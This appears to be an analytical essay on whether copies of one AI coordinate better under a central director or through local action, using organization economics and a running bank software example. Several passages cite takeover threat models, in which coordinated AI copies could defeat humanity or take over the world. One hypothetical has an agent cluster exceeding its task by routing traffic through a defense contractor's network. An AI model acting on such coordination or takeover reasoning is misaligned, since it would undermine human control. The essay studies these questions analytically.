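# Central command or local initiative in large populations of AI instances

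## What it means to direct many instances of one AI

A large AI model is stored as a file containing its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies of the model at once. Each running copy is an instance, with its own instructions, memory and observations. A company that wants a hundred more workers of the same ability can start a hundred more instances without training a new model.

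Companies already put large numbers of instances on a single job. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reported that in 2026 OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a long-open question about the equations of fluid flow. Agents are instances that use software tools and work through many steps on their own. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) gives the figure as 10,000 agents over 88 hours. Smaller teams are an ordinary product feature. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) described how a lead agent in Anthropic's programming tool can hand parts of a task to teammates that work in parallel.

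A large population of AI instances needs a way to decide which instance does what. Under central direction, a single instance, called the director, decides what the others do. Under local action, each instance decides for itself from what it can observe. Armies and firms have long argued over the same choice, and most end up somewhere in between. Unlike soldiers and employees, AI instances are copies of each other, which might change the argument.

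### What copies share and what they do not

Instances of one model share the same weights, so they start with the same skills, general knowledge and trained dispositions. In a 2024 comment that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same static file, which never changes afterward. Two instances have more in common than two officers who took the same course at an academy, because everything about the instances is the same until they start running.

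The instances usually share a stated goal as well, because whoever starts them puts the same sentence in each one's instructions. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists parameters (another word for weights), objectives and preferences as things that several deployments can share. One result is that all the copies have the same habits. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its model to have, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, since its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

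The copies do not share context, which consists of the instructions an instance has received, what it has seen, and what it has done so far in its run. The boundary between what is shared and what is not is fairly sharp because of how a language model works. The model runs every token, which is a word or piece of a word, through the same fixed weights. It also stores a set of vectors for each token, and when it predicts the next token it looks up the stored vectors that are relevant. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate the scale of this for Llama 3 70B, a model they put at no more than a twentieth the size of frontier systems. By the 101st token, each prediction draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from the hundred tokens before it. Because each instance builds its store of vectors from its own conversation, an instance that has been reading billing code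 acts differently from one that has been reading login code, even though their weights are the same.

Beckmann and Butlin also separate three things that people can mean by "the AI". The model is the abstract function that the weights define. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running that function. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Hardware is a poor way to tell instances apart, because one conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California in turn, and one chip can serve many conversations at once. For questions of command, the relevant unit is the virtual instance, because it has a context. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly concludes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the entity we converse with is virtual and tied to the memory of that conversation.

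Instances at different points in a task have different contexts. An instance that joins a project late finds half the work done and has to work out the reasons behind it. Two instances that start with identical contexts will diverge once their environments return different results, such as when a test passes for one and fails for the other. They can also diverge by chance, because a language model normally samples each token from a probability distribution.

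A stated goal also does less to unite instances than it might seem. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, working alongside agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI visits the home because an instance in the group approved a route through a defense contractor's network. They ask whether the eighteen instances are one agent, because they began identical, or eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory. They do not think the copying settles the question, because an agent pursues a task as it understands it and forms subgoals on the way, so a cluster of copies might have identical goals, competing goals or some mixture.

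### Who decides, who knows and who sets the goal

The words "centralized" and "decentralized" conflate three separate questions: who decides, who holds the information, and who sets the goal. Suppose a bank puts a thousand instances to work repairing its software, which runs to several million lines. The bank's engineers set the goal, which is that every test should pass and no customer should notice a change. One instance acts as director, ranks the known faults and assigns each to a worker. The director makes these decisions, but the workers hold most of the information, because each file is read only by the instance that opens it and the director works from summaries.

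The instances could instead work without a director, using a shared list of faults. Each instance takes a fault, marks it as taken, repairs it as it thinks best and writes down what it found. The instances now make decisions locally, but the information has moved to one place and the engineers still set the goal.

Who sets the goals can also vary independently. The bank could bring back the director and have it set only subgoals. For example, it could tell forty instances to get the payments module passing its tests by evening and let them choose the method. Armies have a similar doctrine called mission command. Or each department could give instances its own goal, such as speed for the trading desk and a complete audit trail for compliance, while a single scheduler decides whose change goes in next. Calling that bank "centralized" would describe the scheduler accurately but overlook the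 departments' different goals, which will cause most of the trouble.

Real teams mix the answers in the same way. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Formally, the team was a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. The lead had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and to ask when a task was unclear. Yet each helper worked in its own isolated computer with its own branch of the files, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, post notes and log finished work. The lead therefore had formal authority over the division of work, but the information was spread across the database and a thousand separate contexts, and the goal, a list of 60 statements to prove, came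 from people outside the team.

That last feature is common at present. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, people set the strategy and Claude executes the work. Authority between instances can be one-way by design. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives an instance that directs subagents the standing of an operator or user toward them, so its messages count as instructions, while whatever the subagents send back counts as information for the director to weigh.

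### The dilemma

Central direction gives the parts of a plan a better chance of fitting together, because one instance makes the whole plan. But it takes time. Each report has to reach the director and wait to be read before the director can send an order, and the situation may have changed by the time the order arrives.

The waiting gets worse as the number of instances grows. Suppose each of the bank's thousand instances needs a decision every ten minutes and the director takes five seconds over each. Every 600 seconds would then bring 5,000 seconds of work, more than eight times what one director can do. The figures are invented, but any director has a limit, and past it instances stand idle or the director decides without proper review.

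A lone director is also a single point of failure. If it crashes, the other instances have no orders. If it misreads the specification, it passes the mistake on to everyone, and a thousand instances will do the wrong work even if each does its part competently.

An instance that acts locally can repair a fault when it sees one, without waiting in the queue. The drawback is divergence, where actions fail to fit together because instances know, assume or want different things. Suppose one of the bank's instances finds a function that returns amounts in euros, with decimals. Decimals cause rounding errors, so it changes the function to return whole cents. Another instance is repairing the invoice program, which calls that function and still expects euros. If each tests only its own part, both repairs pass, and a customer who owes €12 gets a bill for €1,200. Both instances did their own tasks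 carefully and had the same weights and stated goal, but the second did not know about the first one's change.

The instances could in principle tell each other everything, but a thousand instances make 499,500 pairs, and every message takes up room in the context of the instance that reads it. An instance that kept up with all the others' work would have little attention left for its own.

How much divergence matters depends on coupling, which is how much the value of one instance's action depends on what the others do. For example, suppose the bank gains 10 if both instances switch to cents, gains 8 if both stay with euros, and loses 50 if they end up with one of each. If the invoice program switches, then switching the function too turns a loss of 50 into a gain of 10, so the change is worth 60. If the invoice program stays with euros, the same change turns a gain of 8 into a loss of 50,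 so it is worth minus 58. The first instance cannot find out which case it is in by being better at editing the function.

When two instances correct the spelling in two unrelated manuals, the value of each correction doesn't depend on what the other instance does. The total value is therefore a sum, V = v₁(a₁) + v₂(a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two instances' actions. With no coupling between their actions, the instances have nothing to coordinate, and each can decide locally without making their actions fit together any worse.

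Engineers can sometimes reduce coupling by how they divide the work. In an earlier proof of the same theorem that Martin describes, each statement and its proof sat in a separate file that compiled independently, which let many agents work at once without editing the same files. Coupling also depends on how agents deal with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a well-defined request and return a well-defined result. They have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

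When tasks depend heavily on one another, local action is dangerous, which is a reason to want a director. But the director also can't take decisions one at a time, so its load grows just when the team most needs it. Human organizations have never solved this problem and rely on compromises. People disagree about whether copies of one AI need a compromise, since some expect instances with the same training and goal to work out what the others will do without asking.

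### Why the answer matters

Estimates of what a large AI population could do often begin with the number of instances. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky argues that the copies could have the advantage over humanity if they coordinated, and he asks the reader to assume that they do. If they got in each other's way instead, they would be a much weaker opponent than one would expect from their number.

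In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes millions of instances that can act independently or, when a task needs it, work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". He calls them a country of geniuses in a datacenter and judges that such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. He considers whether it would choose to the key question, and he doubts that models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. But comparing the instances to a country also assumes that they can make collective choices. Countries do so through governments, with delays and errors, and instances that collaborate only as well as humans do would presumably have the same troubles.

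The economic version of the argument also has skeptics. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) accepts that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but argues that on harder problems the gain from each additional agent shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether, perhaps partly because of how those problems are structured. This doubt concerns the work itself, so it would apply even if all the agents agreed perfectly.

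A large AI population can therefore be formidable in one setting and clumsy in another. A million instances answering separate customers hardly need a common plan, and their output adds up whether or not they could act as one. In a conflict, instances need to coordinate because the opponent reacts and a move in one place changes what is sensible in another, yet they may not have time to ask for instructions.

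## The argument that copies of one AI escape the dilemma

Writers were arguing that copies would coordinate better than people long before anyone could run a thousand instances of a language model. Early versions of the argument concern whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. Its makers could check the loyalties of some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, then run as many more as the work needs. Since experience might change a copy's values, Shulman suggests deleting each copy after a short period of work and starting a fresh one from the same saved state. The copies would have to accept this, and he calls a group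 whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims a superorganism. Such a group could staff a whole army, bureaucracy and police force with members who share one ideology. Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general in an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers AI as well as emulations. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book's third chapter, lists several advantages of digital minds. People can duplicate them at will, the duplicates can have well-aligned goals, and at least some forms of AI could share memories. In another passage, quoted in a comment on Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Bostrom argues that human organizations become less efficient as they grow, partly because workers have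 their own preferences. An AI with "perfectly loyal parts" might avoid much of that inefficiency, and it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

The economist Robin Hanson starts from the same technology as Shulman but expects a much less united society. In *The Age of Em* (2016), all the copies of one person form a clan. Clan members trust each other more than identical twins do, so each clan borrows money, accepts legal liability and negotiates wages as a unit. But the copies have different experiences from the moment of copying, and most work for wages in a very competitive economy. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities. Favoritism among copies is also a bigger problem than family favoritism is today, so copies' loyalty to each other can harm the organization they work for.

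*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a centrally directed Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of "AI Sundar" replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer, while a central "mega-Sundar" learns from everything they see. Patel claims that all members of such a firm would work only toward its profits and would almost never misunderstand each other. He is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

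Together, these claims suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Copies want the same thing.
2. Copies reason alike, so each can predict the others.
3. Copies can pass on what they know quickly and without loss.
4. A director can have more computing power or make copies of itself, so it need not become a bottleneck.

The conclusion is that central direction and local action lead to nearly the same behavior, so neither has its usual drawbacks. If the bank's invoice instance had known about the switch from euros to cents, wanted the whole system to work and reasoned as the director would, it would have done what the director would have ordered, without waiting for the order.

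### Copies want the same thing

Much of the trouble in human organizations comes from people having interests of their own. A manager may hide bad news to get promoted, or two departments may fight over a budget. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which the person doing the work (the agent) has different goals from the person the work is for (the principal). Large groups also suffer from free riding, since each member benefits from the group's success whether or not they contribute. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argues that designers might build minds with no self-interest, whose copies would cooperate without enforcement.

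Dai adds that shared goals would make information easier to obtain. In a human market, buyers won't reveal how much they would pay, because the seller would then charge that amount. A monopolist therefore must set one price for everyone, and some worthwhile sales never happen. Copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could ask each other and expect an honest answer.

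But identical minds can have conflicting wants. Two perfectly selfish copies have the same psychology, yet each wants the last free server for itself. Copies that start out loyal to a common cause can also drift apart as they adapt to different work, and finding and correcting the drift may take a lot of resources.

Hanson makes the point about drift in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias. He also argues that contracts and property rights would provide most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared values, and that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* answered that a large unified organization can tolerate some drift if the rebels are too few or too weak to threaten it. That seems right for a bureaucracy, but less so for a tightly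 coupled task in which one instance can break everyone's work.

Recent legal work also treats common goals as something that must be created. Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company, the A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. The AIs that control an A-corp's money and computing power would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect this incentive, together with selection among companies, to produce organizations with coherent goals. If AIs could rely on their copies to share their goals, they would have less need to choose partners carefully.

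The importance of this premise depends on how much of the human problem comes from conflicting interests. In the discussion under Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that in large companies he had struggled to understand a huge and complex plan, and he didn't think he had been at odds with the company's aims. Dai replied that an organization of fully aligned workers could let its divisions run like separate companies, with a chief executive who looks for the rare cases where they gain by coordinating. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting interests are the larger problem. Dai was still somewhat unsure, mainly because of Hanson's remark about value matching.

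### Copies can predict each other

People spend a lot of effort guessing what colleagues will do and deciding whether to trust them. A copy could instead ask what it would do in the other's place. Hanson describes a way to use this likeness to deal with distrust. Suppose one em has secret information and wants another to accept a decision based on it. Each makes a temporary copy, and the two copies go into a sealed "safe" that lets out only a single bit. The first em's copy explains everything to the second's. From the bit, the second em learns whether it would have agreed if it had heard the secret.

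The safe example works because the temporary copy hears the secret. The bank's invoice instance could not have known that the function had changed without being told, even if it had a perfect model of its colleague's mind. Similarity can even be a handicap, because identical copies in identical positions may all choose the same task.

Reasoning alike is also a disadvantage when a problem needs several approaches. Hanson expects ems on a work team to be similar in social characteristics such as age but to differ in their information sources and thinking styles. Patel's firm uses distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, to produce expert versions of AI Sundar for particular jobs. These versions would have different weights, so they would be harder to predict than exact copies.

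### Copies can pass on what they know

Human speech is slow, and listeners often attach different meanings to the same words. Sotala argues that copies would misunderstand each other less because they have very similar concepts, and that digital minds could send much more information at once. If skills come in separable modules, one mind could learn a skill and give it to all the others. Patel expects models to exchange latent representations, the internal vectors that a model computes with, without having to turn thoughts into words and back.

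However, a memory may make sense only in the mind that formed it. SelfAwarePatterns' *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) explains that a neural network forms memories by changing its connections, and each change is relative to the network's existing state. Two copies with different experiences therefore soon give different meanings to the same memory.

This objection is strongest for emulations. The weights of current language models stay fixed, so two instances can read each other's notes with the same concepts. But each instance must still find and read the text that holds the other's new knowledge, as in the shared database of the Fermat's Last Theorem team. Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe a similar limit in earlier work on uploads, which mostly assumed that copies share their memories from before the copying but are otherwise separate minds.

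Patel wants to go further and have mega-Sundar absorb its copies' lessons, possibly through direct changes to its weights. This would bring back the problem with memories, and in his reply to Shulman, Hanson doubts that merging minds that have adapted to different tasks would be easy. In a footnote, Patel suggests that AIs might still want to communicate in tokens, which lose part of a thought, because having to compress the thought can turn a mass of information into an insight.

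Shulman's way of keeping goals the same also conflicts with sharing knowledge. Deleting a copy after an hour's work prevents drift but discards whatever the copy learned and didn't write down. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three while giving up the chance to learn from their tasks. An organization would have trouble keeping its copies identical while letting them learn on the job.

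### The director can grow

A human chief executive has one brain and limited hours in a day. Patel argues that an AI director's capacity depends only on how many chips it gets, and suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for "mega-Sundar", an AI version of its chief executive. In Hanson's scenario, managers run faster than the ems (emulated human brains) they supervise, so each can oversee more workers.

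*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives an economic model of why capacity matters. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners fail because no single mind can hold everyone's local knowledge. AI could weaken that argument by turning local knowledge into data and processing far more of it.

Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, each with one asset. Joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's investment by λ, but only for the K assets that headquarters can process. Without headquarters, a manager could still get a share α of the return. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to do better when

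λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 managers and α is 0.5. λ has to be above about 15 if headquarters can process only 10 assets, but only above about 1.5 if it can process all 100. In the second case, a modest gain from coordination is enough to justify central ownership.

In the model, the advantage of local ownership is that owners invest more when they could also profit alone. Copies with the same goal wouldn't need that incentive, which strengthens the case for a central director. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect some decisions to stay local in an economy run entirely by AI, because signals take time to travel and no plan can cover every contingency.

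More chips also don't always make a director faster. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much extra processors speed up a program. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). The bank's overloaded director would have to become 8.3 times as fast. If 90% of its work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it 9.9 times as fast, which is enough. If only 80% can, no number of processors will make it more than five times as fast. Decisions that depend on earlier decisions are the hardest to run in parallel, and coupled tasks produce many of them.

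Copying the director gets around this limit by creating several directors, each with its own context. One might approve the switch to cents while another tells the invoice team to keep euros. The bank would then have to choose between central direction and local action again, this time for its directors.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

Central direction becomes easy if reports reach the director quickly and the director can process them all. The other instances don't need to predict each other. They don't need to share the director's goals either, as long as they report honestly and follow orders, although shared goals are a convenient way to get both. Patel's firm works mostly like this.

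To follow one plan without orders, instances need the same information as well as the same goal and planning rule. Let f be the rule by which a model turns a goal and information into a plan for the whole team. A director with information I works out the plan f(I) and sends instance i its part, fᵢ(I). An instance with the same goal, rule and information can work out f(I) itself and do its part without being told. If it has only its own observations, oᵢ, it arrives at fᵢ(oᵢ), which may be a different action. Sharing all the information removes the need for a powerful director, but every instance then has to process everything the director would have processed.

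When one plan is clearly best, as here, any competent instances with the same goal and information should find it, whether or not they are copies. Reasoning alike helps when several plans are equally good. If switching to cents and keeping euros were both worth 10 to the bank, the instances would need to break the tie the same way, and copies might well do so.

Both routes depend on passing on knowledge, so a failure to pass it on weakens the argument most. Shared goals can make instances honest with each other, but their reports still have to arrive in time and be read.

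Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. Fast communication and a powerful director would reduce delay and overload, but they would not remove errors that all the copies share. If f(I) is a mistake, it is the same mistake whether a director works it out once or a thousand copies each work it out. A human subordinate who thinks differently from the commander might object to a bad order, but a copy with the same information as the director would probably have given the same order.

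## What a single director costs: delay, overload and common error

A director gets into difficulty before it runs out of time, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Suppose the bank's director now takes one second over an average decision, so it can make 60 a minute. Each instance needs a decision about every ten minutes, so n instances send n/10 requests a minute. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, the mean time from question to answer, in minutes, is

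1/(60 − n/10).

With 300 instances, an answer takes two seconds on average. With 500 it takes six seconds, with 590 a minute, and with 599 ten minutes. At 600, requests arrive as fast as the director can handle them, and the average wait grows without limit. Someone monitoring the wait while adding instances would see little wrong until the director was near capacity.

The formula assumes that instances keep sending requests while they wait. If they stop work instead, the queue can't grow forever, but with 1,000 instances that each work for ten minutes between questions, about 400 would be idle at any moment.

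The fourth premise of the argument about copies was that a director can grow. If the bank doubles its director's speed, the limit rises to 1,200 instances, and with 590 instances an answer takes about one second. But the limit rises only if the director gets faster relative to the instances it directs. If better chips make everyone twice as fast, each instance needs a decision every five minutes and the limit stays at 600.

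A director could also be a larger model than the instances it directs. In a 2025 interview with Patel, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that chief executives don't have much bigger brains than their workers, whereas a planning model could be orders of magnitude larger than the models carrying out its plans. Such a director might make better decisions, but it would probably take longer over each one, which would lengthen the queue.

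Google's experience suggests that one controller can manage a very large system when its decisions are simple. Google built a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, by Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, reports that Borg runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. According to a 2015 blog summary of the paper, published under the same title, the engineers didn't know the design's limit because they had managed to remove every limit they approached. But Borg's controller only has to match the resources a job requires to machines with room, whereas the bank's director has to read code and judge it.

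### Adding more directors

Extra chips can go into one larger director or several smaller ones. *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) showed that splitting a processing center in two makes sense only if each half, with half the resources, works at more than half the original center's speed. If the task is to combine a thousand reports, each half needs just over 50.1% of that speed to make up for the extra step of joining the two results.

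The director in the earlier Amdahl's law example passes this test easily. If 90% of its work can run in parallel, it is 99% as fast with 500 processors as with 1,000. Two directors with 500 processors each would therefore handle almost twice as many reports as one director with all 1,000. Past a certain size, the bank gains more by adding directors than by enlarging its existing one.

Two of the one-second directors serving a single queue would cut the average answer at 590 instances from a minute to 1.3 seconds. That works if the requests have nothing to do with each other. If they do, each director needs to know what the others have decided. Suppose it takes a director a tenth of a second to read another director's decision. With c directors sharing the work equally, each spends one second on a decision of its own and 0.1(c − 1) seconds reading what the others decide in the meantime. Together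 they make

c/(1 + 0.1(c − 1))

decisions a second. Ten directors make about 5.3, a hundred make about 9.2, and no number of directors reaches 10. The limit has moved from 600 instances to just under 6,000, and more directors won't move it further.

The directors have less to read if each runs its own department and passes up only the decisions that affect another department. If one decision in twenty affects another department, a top director that spends one second on each decision it receives can serve 12,000 instances. If half do, it can serve only 1,200. Coupling between departments therefore limits a hierarchy much as it limits local action.

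In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Roy Radner worked out how fast a hierarchy can turn information into a decision. He treats managers as processors of limited capacity and judges an organization by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to decide. Suppose 992 of the bank's instances each report one fault, and the bank wants to find the most urgent. A director that handles one report a second needs 992 seconds, or more than 16 minutes.

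Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe Radner's fastest tree. With 32 directors, each first goes through 31 reports and keeps the most urgent, which takes 31 seconds. The directors then form pairs, and one of each pair hands its report to the other, which compares the two. Each round halves the number of directors still working, so five rounds leave one. For N reports and P directors, the total time is

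N/P + log₂ P,

which is 36 seconds here. Putting one director over the other 31 would be slower, at 63 seconds, because the top director would have nothing to do for the first 32 seconds and would then have to read 31 results by itself.

If the bank doubles both its instances and its directors, Radner's tree takes only one second longer. Layers remove overload and add little delay, but only for tasks that directors can do in separate pieces and then combine in any grouping, such as adding up costs or finding a maximum. Choosing between euros and cents can't be divided this way, because the right choice for one department depends on what the others choose.

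The tree also loses detail. Each director passes on one report and discards the other 30 in its pile. The top director ends up with the most urgent fault, but it can't see that 40 of the discarded faults came from the same function. It could ask for fuller reports, but then each comparison would take longer.

Layers can also let lower directors make some of the decisions. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, considers a firm that divides a resource among n shops, where each arithmetic step takes one period. A single central office needs 4 + log₂ n periods, so with 1,024 shops its decisions rest on data 14 periods old. If the firm creates 32 divisions of 32 shops, each division can allocate its share using data 9 periods old, but the central office's decisions about the divisions rest on data 18 periods old.

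All the processors in Van Zandt's model share one memory, and communication between them takes no time. The delay comes entirely from computing, so AI copies that could exchange thoughts instantly and perfectly would still face it.

Delay can limit the size of an organization even when its members share the same goals. Van Zandt and Radner (1999) find this in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, using a model without conflicts of interest. Their firm forecasts total demand from many sales offices, and the more fresh information it uses about one office, the less it can use about another. A large firm can't solve this by having each division work like a small firm, because someone must then combine the divisions' forecasts. Size can still be an advantage, since news from one office may help to predict demand at another. Van Zandt and Radner also note that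 better information technology speeds up a firm's competitors, so the firm may not have more time to decide.

### What the director doesn't know

A director with no queue can still decide badly if it lacks the right information. Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) distinguishes general knowledge, such as science, from knowledge of particular circumstances. A shipper might know which freight journeys are half empty this week, or a merchant where to find spare stock. Hayek argued that people can't send all of this to a central board. The board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also keep changing, so he wanted the people familiar with them to make the final decisions.

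Hayek thought that, besides local knowledge, the "man on the spot" needs to know how his decisions fit into the wider economy, and that the price system provides this information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they never learn why it is scarce.

Copying a model gives every instance the same general knowledge, but knowledge of particular circumstances stays with the instance that encounters them, such as the one reading the bank's billing code. Suppose that instance reports to the director that a function "returns the amount owed". That summary is accurate both before and after the switch from euros to cents, so the director can't tell from it that the unit has changed.

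Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that computers already collect much of the knowledge Hayek thought would stay local. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, based on forecasts of customer traffic. Walmart linked all its stores by satellite from 1987, which let managers at headquarters decide what each store should stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to extend this to skills that people have never managed to write down.

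Their reply is even stronger for AI instances than for bakers, because much of what an instance knows about its task is already text in its context. It could send everything to the director, but the director would have to read it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the contexts of 2025's models at between 200,000 and 1 million tokens. If each of the bank's thousand instances had built up 100,000 tokens, the total would be 100 million, a hundred times what the largest of those models could hold. The director could search the text and read only the relevant parts, but it would have to know what to search for. It would have no reason to look up currency units unless it suspected that someone had changed them.

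Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local branches. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a response to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb argues that headquarters often holds the knowledge that is hard to write down. A restaurant chain's head office may know far more about marketing and supply than the people running its branches. AI could give a local owner those skills and reduce the need for a head office. Instances of one model are already in this position, since each worker is as skilled as a director running the same weights. The bank's instances would have no reason to refer decisions to the director for its expertise, only for its wider view.

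That wider view gets harder to maintain as the AI population grows. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu's colleague Ege Erdil agreed that AI weakens the traditional arguments against central planning, but guessed that planning still wouldn't be optimal. Besiroglu was cautious because a larger economy is also more complex, so a planner has to gather and process more information. Patel's example was that Apple could perhaps run the economy of Uruk, a city in ancient Mesopotamia, but not today's world economy.

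Two works from 2026 don't settle this dispute, though both look like direct tests of it. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated economies with 150 sectors under a central planner and under two kinds of market. The planner's average welfare loss in the ten main worlds was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the basic market and 0.27 for one with added trading and hedging. However, Fernández Salguero explains that the design favored the planner. The planner used a table of what each sector needs from the others, which the market's firms didn't have, and in a typical world about 41% of sectors had no firm.

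On Hayek's side, *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) proves that a general version of the planner's problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every economy and policy goal that the paper's formal language can describe, whether some allocation achieves the goal. But a planner only has to deal with its own economy. The result also does little to favor local action by AI instances, because a thousand instances exchanging messages are running an algorithm too.

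### A director that stops and a director that is wrong

A director that stops is the easier failure to deal with. Borg's controller runs on five machines, which use a protocol called Paxos to agree on a shared record and can keep running as long as three of them work. The bank could similarly keep a standby director, but the standby would need the director's context as well as its weights. The director would therefore have to save its decisions as it makes them, which would slightly delay each one.

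A standby doesn't help when the director is running normally but has misread the specification, because a standby with the same weights and the same record will probably misread it too. Paxos doesn't catch the error either, since it only makes sure that the five machines agree on what the controller decided.

Having several copies of the director vote reduces only some mistakes. Suppose a director gets 10% of decisions wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority of five copies will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the errors come from a misleading sentence in the specification that every copy reads the same way, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time. The bank would do better to ask a different model, or to ask the person who wrote the sentence.

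A single director's mistake also affects every instance at once. If a thousand instances decide for themselves and each has an independent 10% chance of error, about a hundred will be wrong. If a director with the same chance of error decides for all of them, usually none will be wrong, but one time in ten they all will be. The average number of errors is the same in both cases.

Whether a common error is worse than scattered ones depends on the task. In the earlier example, a director that wrongly keeps euros everywhere earns the bank 8 instead of 10, but if one instance alone makes that mistake, the bank loses 50. When it matters most that all instances do the same thing, a common error can do less harm than scattered ones. But if the director has misunderstood what the customer wants, the bank would be better off if some instances had understood it.

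But a director can also catch workers' mistakes. Schulte and Grüner discuss an earlier model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in which a hierarchy retests every project that a subordinate accepts. The hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects than a system where any member can approve a project alone, though it also turns down more good ones. If a worker overlooks 10% of faulty repairs, and a director independently overlooks 10% of those that reach it, 1% of the faulty repairs get through.

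Copies may do much worse than that. Suppose a worker overlooks 10 of every 100 faulty repairs, and 8 of those 10 are of a kind that the model always overlooks. A director running the same model will miss those 8 and catch nearly all of the other 2, so about 8% of faulty repairs get through.

Schulte and Grüner's own model has a similar weakness when applied to copies, because it assumes that managers make mistakes independently. Its managers sometimes discard the better of two options by accident. If that happens in 1% of comparisons, a single director going through the 992 fault reports finds the most urgent one only about 10% of the time, because the right report may have to survive hundreds of comparisons. Radner's tree of 32 directors finds it about 81% of the time, and the arrangement with one director over 31 others about 73%. But if the directors are copies of an AI model that always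 underrates rounding errors, every director in the tree will discard a report about such an error.

A director is most useful for catching mistakes that no worker has enough information to see. In the bank, a director with the same weights as the workers could have noticed the mismatch between euros and cents by reading both changes together.

But this checking takes time. If reading the related code adds two seconds to every decision, the director can make only 20 a minute, and its limit falls from 600 instances to 200. The bank could check only changes to functions that other programs use. That would still have caught the switch to cents. If one change in ten needs this check, the average decision takes 1.2 seconds and the limit is 500.

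## Why shared goals do not remove the cost of separate information

Economists use team theory to study groups whose members all want the same thing. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) calls such a group a team. Its members see different things and control different actions, but they share one payoff, so nobody has a reason to lie or shirk. Few human groups are like that, but copies of one AI with the same instructions might be. Team theory therefore describes what would still go wrong if the first premise of the argument, that copies want the same thing, were completely true.

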